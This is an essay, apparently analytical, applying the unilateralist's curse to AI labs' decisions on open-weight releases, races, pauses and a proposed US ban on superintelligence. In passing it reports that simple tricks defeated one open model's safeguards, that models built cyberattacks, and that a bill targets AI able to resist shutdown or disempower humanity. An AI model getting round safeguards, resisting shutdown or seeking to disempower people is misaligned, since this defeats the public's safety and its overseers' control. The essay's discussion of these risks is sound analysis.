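Participants in the experiments showed two opposing tendencies. They often imposed an event that, judging by their own information, looked only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might know more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome, so they sometimes declined to impose an event that seemed desirable. The first tendency was usually stronger, so participants imposed events too often. Fear of responsibility reduced this problem when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high.

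*Unilateralist*, Baldava's 2025 computer simulation, reproduces the rules of one of the games. A reward is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group opens box A unless at least one player chooses box B. Each player privately receives a hint about which box holds the reward, along with the probability (51% to 100%) that the hint is correct. Before playing, each player sets a threshold and chooses box B only if a hint for B is at least that likely to be correct.

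Baldava estimated typical thresholds from the results of Lewis and colleagues and approximated the best ones with a formula. In a group of three playing for one cent, people set an average threshold of about 76%, and the best is about 75%. In a group of 40, people still choose about 77%, but the best is 96%. Players are about right in a small group, perhaps by luck, but they hardly adjust as the group grows. If all 40 used a threshold of 77%, they would open box B in 89% of the rounds in which the reward was in box A. At 96%, they would do so in only 6% of those rounds and would miss the reward in box B just 4% of the time.

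Careful players do much better in this game than in the model with 75% signals because some of the hints are nearly conclusive, and a large group can wait until someone receives one. Labs that face a new kind of danger may never get evidence that strong, so careful silence would probably work less well for them than it does in the game.

Baldava estimates that raising the reward to a dollar increased people's thresholds by about four percentage points. The best threshold does not change with the reward, because both kinds of mistake cost the same amount. In a group of three, the extra caution makes players slightly too reluctant to choose box B, while in a group of 40 it corrects only a small part of the error. Baldava made the simulation for a course and its figures are approximate, so they are better evidence of the pattern than of the exact size of the effects.

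If professionals behave similarly, the number of actors should affect the kind of mistake they make. Fear of blame may restrain a handful of leading labs that all know a model is dangerous, perhaps too much. Thousands of developers who can modify and republish the same open weights are more like the group of 40. Each may feel that a threshold of 77% is cautious, without realising how many others are making the same decision.

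AI agents may come to make some of these choices. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a game in which language models played governments in a dispute over Greenland. The escalation rate was 16.1% when one player acted as a visible spoiler and 22.2% in the comparison version. This was the opposite of the expected result, possibly because the spoiler's behaviour led the other players to coordinate on restraint. The governments had conflicting interests, so the game does not test whether AI agents would correct for the curse. A direct test could use the two boxes with language models as the players, and check whether they raise their thresholds as the group grows.

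## One lab releases or deploys

A lab can publish a model's weights, offer the model through a website or app, or start training a more powerful one. Bostrom and colleagues' theory fits publishing weights best, because one lab can do it alone and anyone can then use the weights, whatever the other labs think. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the UK's AI Security Institute warns that the growing hacking capabilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

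The example of the five labs doesn't perfectly match real releases. All five hold the same model, so it makes no difference which one publishes it. Real labs publish different models at different times, and the harm from each release depends partly on what is already public, since criminals gain little from a second model that can do no more than the first.

### GPT-2

An early case was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The model, which would now seem weak, had 1.5 billion parameters and could write several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI said in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version, because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

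OpenAI could delay its own release, but it could not stop others from releasing similar models. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had trained a copy of its model and intended to publish it. He changed his mind after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. In *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019), he explained that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers needed shared safety norms before then. His restraint did not bind anyone else, and ten weeks later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, published their own version, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

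Gokaslan and Cohen argued in *OpenGPT-2* (2019) that many other people could also replicate GPT-2, so withholding their own copy would achieve little. Labs still use this argument, but it is weaker than it looks. If others are about to publish an equivalent model, releasing one only makes it available sooner, which does little good as well as little harm. If nobody else would publish one, the argument is false, and the others' restraint is a reason to doubt that the release is wise.

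This release seems to have done little damage. When OpenAI published the full model in November, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was therefore a unilateralist situation but probably not an instance of the curse, which requires the step to be harmful. It is better evidence of how fast the number of actors can grow, since only OpenAI had such a model in February and two graduates could make one by August.

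### Open weights in 2026

By 2026 companies in several countries were publishing the weights of far more capable models. Moonshot AI, based in Beijing, announced Kimi K3 in July and an upgrade, K3.1 Pro, in October. Another Chinese company, Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 in August. The French company Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 model in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December, pitching it as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

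The AI Security Institute estimates that open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones, according to The Decoder. If that is right, a leading lab that withholds a dangerous capability delays its spread by roughly half a year.

Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April, but this only delayed the spread of similar capabilities. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), researchers at Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 was also good at building complete cyberattacks without human help. Simple tricks defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, but did not work against Claude models with safeguards. The delay was still useful because it gave Anthropic's partners, who had access to Mythos Preview, time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

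Z.ai also restricted access, but for a much shorter time. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that the company first gave GLM-5.3 only to trusted partners and launched a service that uses the model to find flaws in code. It published the weights within weeks. Both companies had built models with similar skills and saw some reason to wait. They disagreed about how long, and the shorter wait determined when everyone else got access.

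It is too early to say whether Z.ai was wrong to release GLM-5.3. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56. Blanco also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who pointed out in October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in more than a month since its release. This is only weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, because attackers rarely reveal their tools. Defenders can also use the model. If the release turns out to have done more good than harm, it will be a case in which the freedom to act alone helped.

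Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training so that publishing the model would not extend what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the published version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material and 33.3% for the older K3. Removing the material doubled the failure rate, but K3.1 Pro kept about five sixths of the improvement over K3.

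The cut achieved Moonshot's stated aim. An open model from its rival DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test, below the uncut K3.1 Pro and above the published one. Moonshot's policy is more careful than a naive actor's, because Moonshot considered what its release would add to the danger. But the policy lets the least cautious lab set the standard, since whenever one lab publishes a more dangerous model, every lab with this policy can move up to the new level.

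The most capable open model for hacking changes quickly. In June it was Z.ai's GLM-5.2. NIST, the US standards agency, then found that Kimi K3 outperformed it, and by September NIST had found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most capable.

### Offering a model through an interface

The theory of the unilateralist's curse fits less well when a lab keeps the weights and offers the model only through its own servers, because the lab can screen requests, close accounts and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Two American models went offline for 18 days in June 2026, which shows that a model can be withdrawn even after a worldwide launch.

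Differences between the labs' safeguards also matter more here, which weakens the correction a lab makes for the case where its own choice is decisive. If four labs decline to deploy their own systems, their decisions may reflect only the state of their own safeguards and give a fifth lab no evidence about its system.

However, a lab can't take back everything, because rivals can train their own models on a deployed model's answers, a technique called distillation. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. If the accusation is correct, some abilities that Anthropic had put behind safeguards ended up in weights that anyone can download. A lab deciding whether to deploy a model should therefore consider what other models could learn from its outputs, as well as what its users might do.

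### Starting a dangerous training run

The most serious step would be training a system that nobody can control. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply the curse to this decision in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that even developers who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious one may determine the outcome for everyone.

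Like publishing weights, a training run takes only one lab, and the result could be irreversible. But far fewer actors can afford a training run, and the leading lab faces a difficulty that Lab E did not. It is often the first lab able to take the step. Its rivals' inaction may mean only that they lack the chips or have not yet had the idea, in which case it is not evidence about the danger. A lab in this position can't infer its rivals' judgement from what they do, and would have to ask them.

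Outsiders may also learn of a training run only after it has finished, because a lab can begin one in secret and competition gives it a reason to keep the run secret. A lab that publishes weights, however, has to do so openly, so others have a chance to object when it announces its plans.

### How a race differs from the curse

Labs in a race knowingly accept risks, either for gain or because they fear a rival, rather than misjudging the common good. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race.

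In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so a team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

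Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so its expected payoff rises by εse/µ. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

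Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies all three formulas with e = 0.5. With a larger µ, the result depends more on skill and less on cutting corners.

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
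| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, as in the unilateralist's curse. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and with five teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

More competitors change how much risk each team is willing to take. They do not add to the danger through mistakes, as extra labs do in the unilateralist's curse, because every team knows exactly how likely its AI is to cause a disaster. If enmity between the teams fell to zero, they would all choose complete safety.

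The race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, whereas labs facing the curse would make fewer mistakes if they compared their estimates of the harm. These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. Labs facing both problems would do best to share what they know about dangers and keep their progress secret, but this is difficult when the evidence of danger is a demonstration of what a new model can do.

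In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race. They paired 338 participants, who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development paid more and moved a player forward one and a half steps instead of one. It also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

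Neither raising the maximum from 60% to 90% nor people's general attitude to risk significantly affected how often they chose the unsafe option. They were more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, was less certain because it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment shows that people copy a rival's unsafe choice when they risk harming only themselves, but does not test whether they would endanger everyone else.

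Races and honest mistakes can make each other worse. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a study of how AI could threaten humanity's survival, treats unsafe races and the failure to recognise a dangerous system as separate risks. It argues that races make this failure more likely, because competing teams are tempted to move resources from safety to capabilities. In terms of the unilateralist's curse, a race makes labs more prone to error as well as more eager to release or deploy.

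### Deploying first because a rival is careless

A lab might also race for an unselfish reason, to protect everyone from rivals it believes are less careful. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) models this motive and presents the result as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse.

In Tan's model, two countries compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work that people can. The first to deploy pays a cost, I. With probability π the system is safe and the leader receives its value, V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, which costs each country D. In the simplest version the follower receives nothing if the system is safe, but it suffers just as much from a catastrophe. The payoffs are:

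Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a country leads or follows, so its size doesn't affect this choice. A country prefers leading to following whenever V is greater than I/π. But leading is better than having no AGI at all only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the gap between these two values the suicide region. For example, if I = 1, D = 10 and π = 80%, each country will race to deploy once V passes 1.25, although deployment has a positive expected value only if V is above 3.75.

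Tan then supposes that a country believes its own system would be safer than its rival's. This makes following look worse, because the country thinks its rival is more likely to cause a catastrophe. If it puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 75%, it will deploy once V passes 0.63. If D rises from 10 to 15, the threshold falls to 0.31. So the countries that most fear a catastrophe and their rival's carelessness deploy soonest.

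This result is plausible and worrying, but it does not formalise the curse. Tan has only two countries, and they do not share an aim, since each wants the prize for itself. Tan also fixes their beliefs about each other by assumption instead of treating them as estimates with errors. A country that was right about its rival's carelessness would behave the same way.

The two models also make opposite assumptions about what happens if an actor waits. Tan's country expects its rival to deploy, whereas a careful actor in a unilateralist situation considers the case in which nobody else would. If the rival would hold back, the country should compare deployment with no AGI at all. Its threshold would then be 3.75 when D = 10 and 5 when D = 15, so greater fear of a catastrophe would make it more patient. Concern about safety can therefore be a reason to hurry or to wait, depending on what the rival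 would do, and a country that expects its rival to deploy may cause a race by hurrying.

The situation would be closer to the curse if labs had to estimate how careful they were compared with their rivals. Suppose five labs are equally careful, but each has an even chance of judging itself safer than the rest. If their errors are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one will believe it has a duty to go first. Tan quotes the heads of several leading companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and xAI's Elon Musk, as justifying their own participation in roughly this way, though they cannot all be right that they are the safest.

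### Whether the labs' motives fit the theory

An obvious objection to applying the curse to AI is that labs are businesses, and even giving a model away can serve a company's interests. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it announced Kimi K3, because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Publishing the weights would let other companies run the model on their own machines, which would spread its use. Moonshot may have wanted to prevent harm when it later decided to remove hacking material, but it also had reason to look responsible. Constantin notes that the White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips.

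Commercial interests can also lead labs to exaggerate danger. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and its warning about GLM-5.3 concerned a cheaper competitor. The warning could still be correct, and NIST's assessment supports part of it. But labs that publish weights and labs that criticise them both have commercial reasons to believe their own claims.

Mathematically, a private gain has the same effect as optimism. If each of five labs would earn the equivalent of 0.5 from a release, the risk that at least one releases rises from 58% to 84%, just as it would if each had overrated the release by 0.5. The calculation therefore still applies when labs have a commercial motive, although sharing estimates would not remove that motive.

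Another objection is that the labs face no trap. Their leaders would die in a global catastrophe like everyone else, and would share in the cures and wealth AI might bring. On this view, they have good reason to weigh the risks properly, and they continue because they think the benefits are larger, disagreeing with their critics as people do about most technologies.

This objection has some force against theories of a race, but much less against the curse, which requires only an ordinary disagreement about facts between actors who can each go ahead alone. The objection is stronger when people disagree about values. If one lab cares more about curing diseases soon and another cares more about avoiding a small chance of extinction, neither has made an error, and there is no single correct answer that both are trying to estimate.

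The leaders' exposure to the danger may also restrain them less than it seems. A lab that believes its rivals already create a 10% risk of catastrophe may weigh the full benefit of being ahead against only the one percentage point that its own haste would add. Its rivals can reason the same way, and the risk each lab adds becomes part of the next lab's baseline.

The labs' political behaviour is partial evidence of whether optimism or competition drives their pace. Labs that were confident in their pace would have no reason to ask for a rule that slowed them all down, but labs that felt forced to keep up with competitors might ask for one while continuing at full speed. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown, and Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). This suggests that competition now explains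 more of the pace of frontier training than honest optimism does. It is weaker evidence about open weights, where Z.ai and its critics still appear to disagree about whether the release was harmful at all.

### How many AI projects there should be

If every additional actor increases the risk, it might be safer to have fewer AI projects. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects aiming at AGI in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They also expect better algorithms to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware in the long run, which would increase the number of projects.

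One argument for having fewer projects is that each one adds risk, even if every lab judges the danger correctly. Suppose that each project has a 5% chance of producing an uncontrollable system. The total risk is 5% with one project, 14% with three, and 26% with six. The curse adds to this risk, because labs that underestimate the danger are the most likely to go ahead.

This calculation assumes that each project trains one dangerous system. A single project that trained six would run the same total risk if each system were equally and independently dangerous. Merging projects therefore helps only if it leads to fewer dangerous training runs or better checks before each one. It could do both, since a project without close rivals is under less pressure to rush. For a similar reason, Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge.

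Anyone who steals a model's weights can also publish them, which adds another actor. Suppose a thief would have a 30% chance of success against a single well-guarded project. With three projects and a 20% chance of success against each, the chance of at least one theft would be 49%.

The strongest reason to keep several projects is that a single project would concentrate a great deal of power. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) quotes Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, who considers this the clearest argument for open models. Rendall and colleagues raise a related concern about countries in reply to the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argued in 2024 that the United States should build a large lead over China so that it could give up some of that lead to work on safety. They argue that an American monopoly could also empower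 a dictator at home, and that the government might not use its lead for safety.

Several projects may also be better than one at finding solutions. A responsible lab could discover a reliable way to control AI and share it with the rest, or produce such clear evidence of danger that governments step in. Suppose that six projects act one after another, and each has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and a 20% chance of finding a method that makes all later projects safe. The chance of disaster is then 16% instead of 26%, though still higher than the 5% risk from a single attempt. The reduction depends on a project making the discovery before a disaster happens and giving it to its competitors.

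A single project also has nobody to correct it. If its director alone decides about the harmful release with V = −1, the chance of a mistake is still 16%. If the former heads of five labs run the project together and act on the average of their independent estimates, the chance falls to about 1%. So a merger can remove the curse without improving the decision much if the people who used to disagree in public now work for one person who makes the final decision.

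## One lab or one country stops its own work

A unilateral pause is a halt by one lab or country, whether or not others halt. Unlike a release, it leaves the others free to go on. A joint pause works only if all capable actors keep to it. People often confuse the two kinds of pause. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue by the blogger Scott Alexander, a supporter proposes that the United States and China both stop training new models while continuing to run existing ones. The opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead while America paused.

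### What one lab's pause changes

Suppose Lab A, which estimated the value of the release at −2.1, gives up AI altogether. Lab E still releases the model. When V = −1 and Lab A has decided against a release, the chance that at least one of the other four labs releases the model is 50%, whether Lab A keeps its copy or deletes it.

If a lab chosen at random left before anyone had made an estimate, the risk would fall from 58% to 50%, because there would be one fewer chance of a mistake. But the most worried labs are the most likely to stop, and they were already the least likely to release the model, so their leaving would lower the risk by less. Lab E's departure would lower it most, but Lab E sees no reason to leave.

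The basic model covers only whether anyone takes the step, but a leading lab's pause can affect when it happens. Suppose the leader is three months ahead. If it stops for six weeks, no rival overtakes it, and the world's most capable model improves about six weeks later. If it stops for good, the second lab reaches the same level three months later and carries on. A leader can therefore delay the frontier by no more than its lead unless its pause also slows its rivals, and a lab in third place can't delay it at all.

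These leads are short. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

A leader's pause may also slow the labs behind it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect slower progress in the United States to slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. The pause could then delay AI progress by more than the leader's lead. The size of the extra delay depends on how much of the rivals' progress comes from the leader, which is hard for outsiders to judge.

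Finally, a pause gives the other labs evidence. In the earlier worked example, Lab E expected the release to be worth +0.15 when it relied only on its own estimate. If Lab A announces that it is stopping because its estimate is negative, Lab E should lower its expectation to −0.21 and keep the model private. If Lab A also publishes its estimate of −2.1, Lab E's expectation should fall to −0.6.

A careful lab would already have allowed for the others' silence, so the announcement matters most to a naive lab, which overlooks silence but may notice a rival giving up revenue. This is a good reason to stop publicly instead of quietly. The announcement won't work if Lab E can attribute the pause to something else, such as Lab A running short of chips or money.

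### Why a joint pause is fragile

A joint pause would bind Lab E as well as Lab A, but any one member can prevent or end it. If stopping would do good (V = +1), the chance that at least one of the five labs refuses to join, or joins and then breaks away, is 58%, the same as for any good step that needs all of them. The theory therefore predicts that the lab most optimistic about AI will break the pause, even if all five want what is best for the world. With only two labs the risk is 29%, so a smaller pact is easier to maintain, but it leaves more labs outside.

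Negotiating a pact may reduce this risk. The labs have to share their views, so a lab that wants to leave knows that the others disagree. If the others have promised to pause only while everyone does, a lab that leaves also restarts the race, so it should compare the pause with that race, not with a world in which it alone continues. However, a pause has to last, and each review or change of management gives every member another chance to decide to resume.

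Whether breaking a pause would do harm depends partly on whether the world could restart AI development later. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, sees little risk that the world would go an extremely long time without restarting, since people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She thinks the harm from stopping too much is tiny compared with the harm from stopping too little.

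wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, takes the opposite view. Progress depends on a surge of investment, and once a pause breaks the momentum, markets may not provide the money again. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. On that view a worldwide pause would itself be a branch point, and the lab that broke it might be doing good. The argument has much less force against a pause by one lab, because investors could move their money to its rivals.

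### The debate over "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"

In autumn 2026 Alexander published *Against SURA*, which started a long argument among people who mostly agree that advanced AI is dangerous. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alexander's definition in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under SURA, a company that takes the danger seriously must stop even if it expects the race to continue without it. Its employees should resign, even those who work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend). A country that takes the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whatever other countries do. Alexander adds that SURA has "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway".

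Alexander also wants a joint pause, which he calls Plan A. But according to Mowshowitz's summary, he thinks it probably won't happen, so many of the good outcomes depend on Plan C, his name for everything else. As Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes Plan C, the labs that care most about alignment first widen their lead over the others. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause and put all their effort into making one system safe. They release it just before the less careful labs catch up.

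Alexander argues that SURA ruins this plan. The companies and employees who respond to a call to stop are the ones who already worry about the danger, so the race would continue without them. The same happens when Lab A leaves the group of five and Lab E remains. Alexander's case is stronger than that example suggests, because a careful lab that stays might win the race and use its lead to work on safety. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander also thinks that SURA makes even a joint pause less likely.

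*Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) supports Alexander with an economic argument. Safety measures such as extra monitoring and delays take money and time, and a company can adopt them only if it has a lead and some market power. Decker argues that if the leading companies paused now, the others would catch up and companies would take greater risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker writes that his views are independent of the company.

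The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks that Alexander argued against a weak version of a unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a version that includes a plan for what to do if the pause fails. A leading lab would announce that it had stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It would move the staff to alignment and product work rather than lay them off. If the pause did not lead others to stop, the lab would start training again.

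Irving doubts that labs would find it easier to promise to stop if their rivals do than to stop alone. Such a promise would oblige a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, which companies rarely do. A company that pauses alone can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, then adapt the definition as others join.

Mowshowitz starts instead from the claim that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. He agrees with Alexander that a joint pause will probably not happen and that the world must prepare for failure, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he argues that this applies to the world as a whole, and that each person or group need not split its effort between the two plans. He also expects reasonable forms of SURA to help Plan C slightly, though he is unsure, and thinks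 extreme forms could hurt it.

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He thinks it amounts to an openly nationalist race for power, because each side believes it is good and speeds up to get ahead of the bad. He appeals to a version of the golden rule that Alexander had defended in earlier essays, which says that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that.

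This objection resembles the unilateralist's curse. If the most careful lab should race, every lab that believes it is the most careful will race. Among several equally careful labs, at least one is likely to believe this about itself. The objection is weaker if outsiders can tell which labs are more careful, as Alexander thinks they can.

Pace (2026) quotes part of Alexander's answer in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*. Alexander repeats that his first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, which he accepts might fail. But if a side tries its hardest to reach a bargain and fails, he sees no reason to press the better side to surrender. He wouldn't ask Ukraine to stop fighting because war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

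Pace answers with other analogies. Suppose drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a second group arms to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, once it has stopped the cartels, should reward the second group or arrest it too. In another analogy, a company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday device, arguing that its staff are more upstanding than its rival's.

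### What the disagreement turns on

The analogies differ in where the danger comes from. Ukraine's army makes Ukraine safer because it threatens the invaders, while the second doomsday device could kill everyone no matter who built it. A careful lab reduces the danger of advanced AI by winning the race if most of that danger comes from careless or malicious developers, but its system adds to the danger if most of it comes from building something that nobody yet knows how to control.

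In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley illustrates Alexander's side of this question with hypothetical numbers. If things go well 80% of the time when a careful lab wins the race, and 60% of the time when another lab does, then stopping alone is a bad bet for the careful lab.

This leaves out the chance that stopping brings about a joint pause. Suppose that a joint pause would lead to a good outcome 95% of the time, and has a 10% chance of happening if the careful lab keeps going. Continuing then gives an 81.5% chance of a good outcome. If the lab stops permanently, it has to raise the chance of a joint pause to 61% to match that. It is hard to believe one company could do so.

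If a careful winner is only slightly safer, with a 65% chance of a good outcome instead of 80%, stopping permanently is worthwhile once it raises the chance of a joint pause from 10% to 23%. Irving's conditional pause also changes the calculation. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80% if the careful lab never pauses, and 77% if it pauses, finds that nobody follows, and restarts with a smaller lead. Pausing is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of a joint pause to 25%.

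The two sides differ mainly over how much safety a careful lab can gain from its lead, and over how much its pause would influence others. The evidence on the first point doesn't favour Plan C. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects that Anthropic will have less than a month of lead to use for alignment work when the critical moment comes. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which is far longer than any lab's lead. There is even less evidence on the second point, since no leading lab has tried a full pause.

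Agreement on these numbers would not settle the whole dispute. Someone who thinks it is wrong in itself to build a system that might kill everyone will not build one to improve the odds by a few percentage points. Alexander's critics differ on how far they accept this reasoning. Mowshowitz says he does not judge acts by fixed moral rules, but he still finds the charge against the labs persuasive.

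### What the labs promise to do alone

In November 2026, Anthropic made a small unilateral delay. It put off pretraining its next model (the first main stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January, because it had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models. Lotz (2026) reported the delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called the delay very substantial for such a close race and said that no safety incident had prompted it.

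Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The two assessments are compatible. Anthropic delayed one training run but continued the rest of its research, so it can recover most of the lost time.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was a real pause, since Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and already planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training. Another replied that a staff member would probably expose such a public deception. Rivals face the same uncertainty, and they will learn little about the danger from a pause they suspect is convenient for the lab.

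Anthropic has made other commitments without waiting for its rivals. It has begun to work with outside evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. It will also try a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model to help build the next one. By Lifland's estimates, this waiting period matters more than the six-week delay that made the headlines. He estimates that if the company kept to it throughout takeoff, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

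Amodei opposes a complete pause. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He adds that if Anthropic came to believe it couldn't be built safely, "we would stop". As worded, this promise applies whatever rivals do, so it goes further than Plan C, but it relies entirely on the company's own judgement. If every lab made the same promise, the lab that most underestimated the danger would be the last to stop, and under the unilateralist's curse that lab's decision determines the outcome.

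The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A lab has good reason to want such an exception, since strict safeguards on its own model achieve less once an equally dangerous model is available without them. However, like Moonshot's policy on hacking skills, the exception lets the least cautious lab set the standard for others.

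Many people at these companies doubt that promises by individual labs will be enough. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

### A ban in one country

A government can solve part of the problem by binding all the labs in its territory at once. On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to do this in the United States. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on other advanced AI.

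The ban covers two kinds of system. The first is AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing the US government. Depending on how officials interpret "a broad range", the first definition could cover systems not much more capable than those already on sale.

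The pause on advanced AI would last until a new federal department had set rules and procedures for reviewing models. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems. The department would monitor frontier models throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

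Under the bill, American labs would pause jointly, with a strong penalty for any that broke the pause, but the United States would be pausing unilaterally. The sponsors want the government to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere, but in their summary neither the ban nor the pause depends on other countries agreeing. The pause ends when the new department is ready, with no provision for ending it sooner if China races ahead. In that respect the bill is closer to SURA than to Irving's proposal.

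Employees of leading labs, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the bill. Cappelletti considers it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

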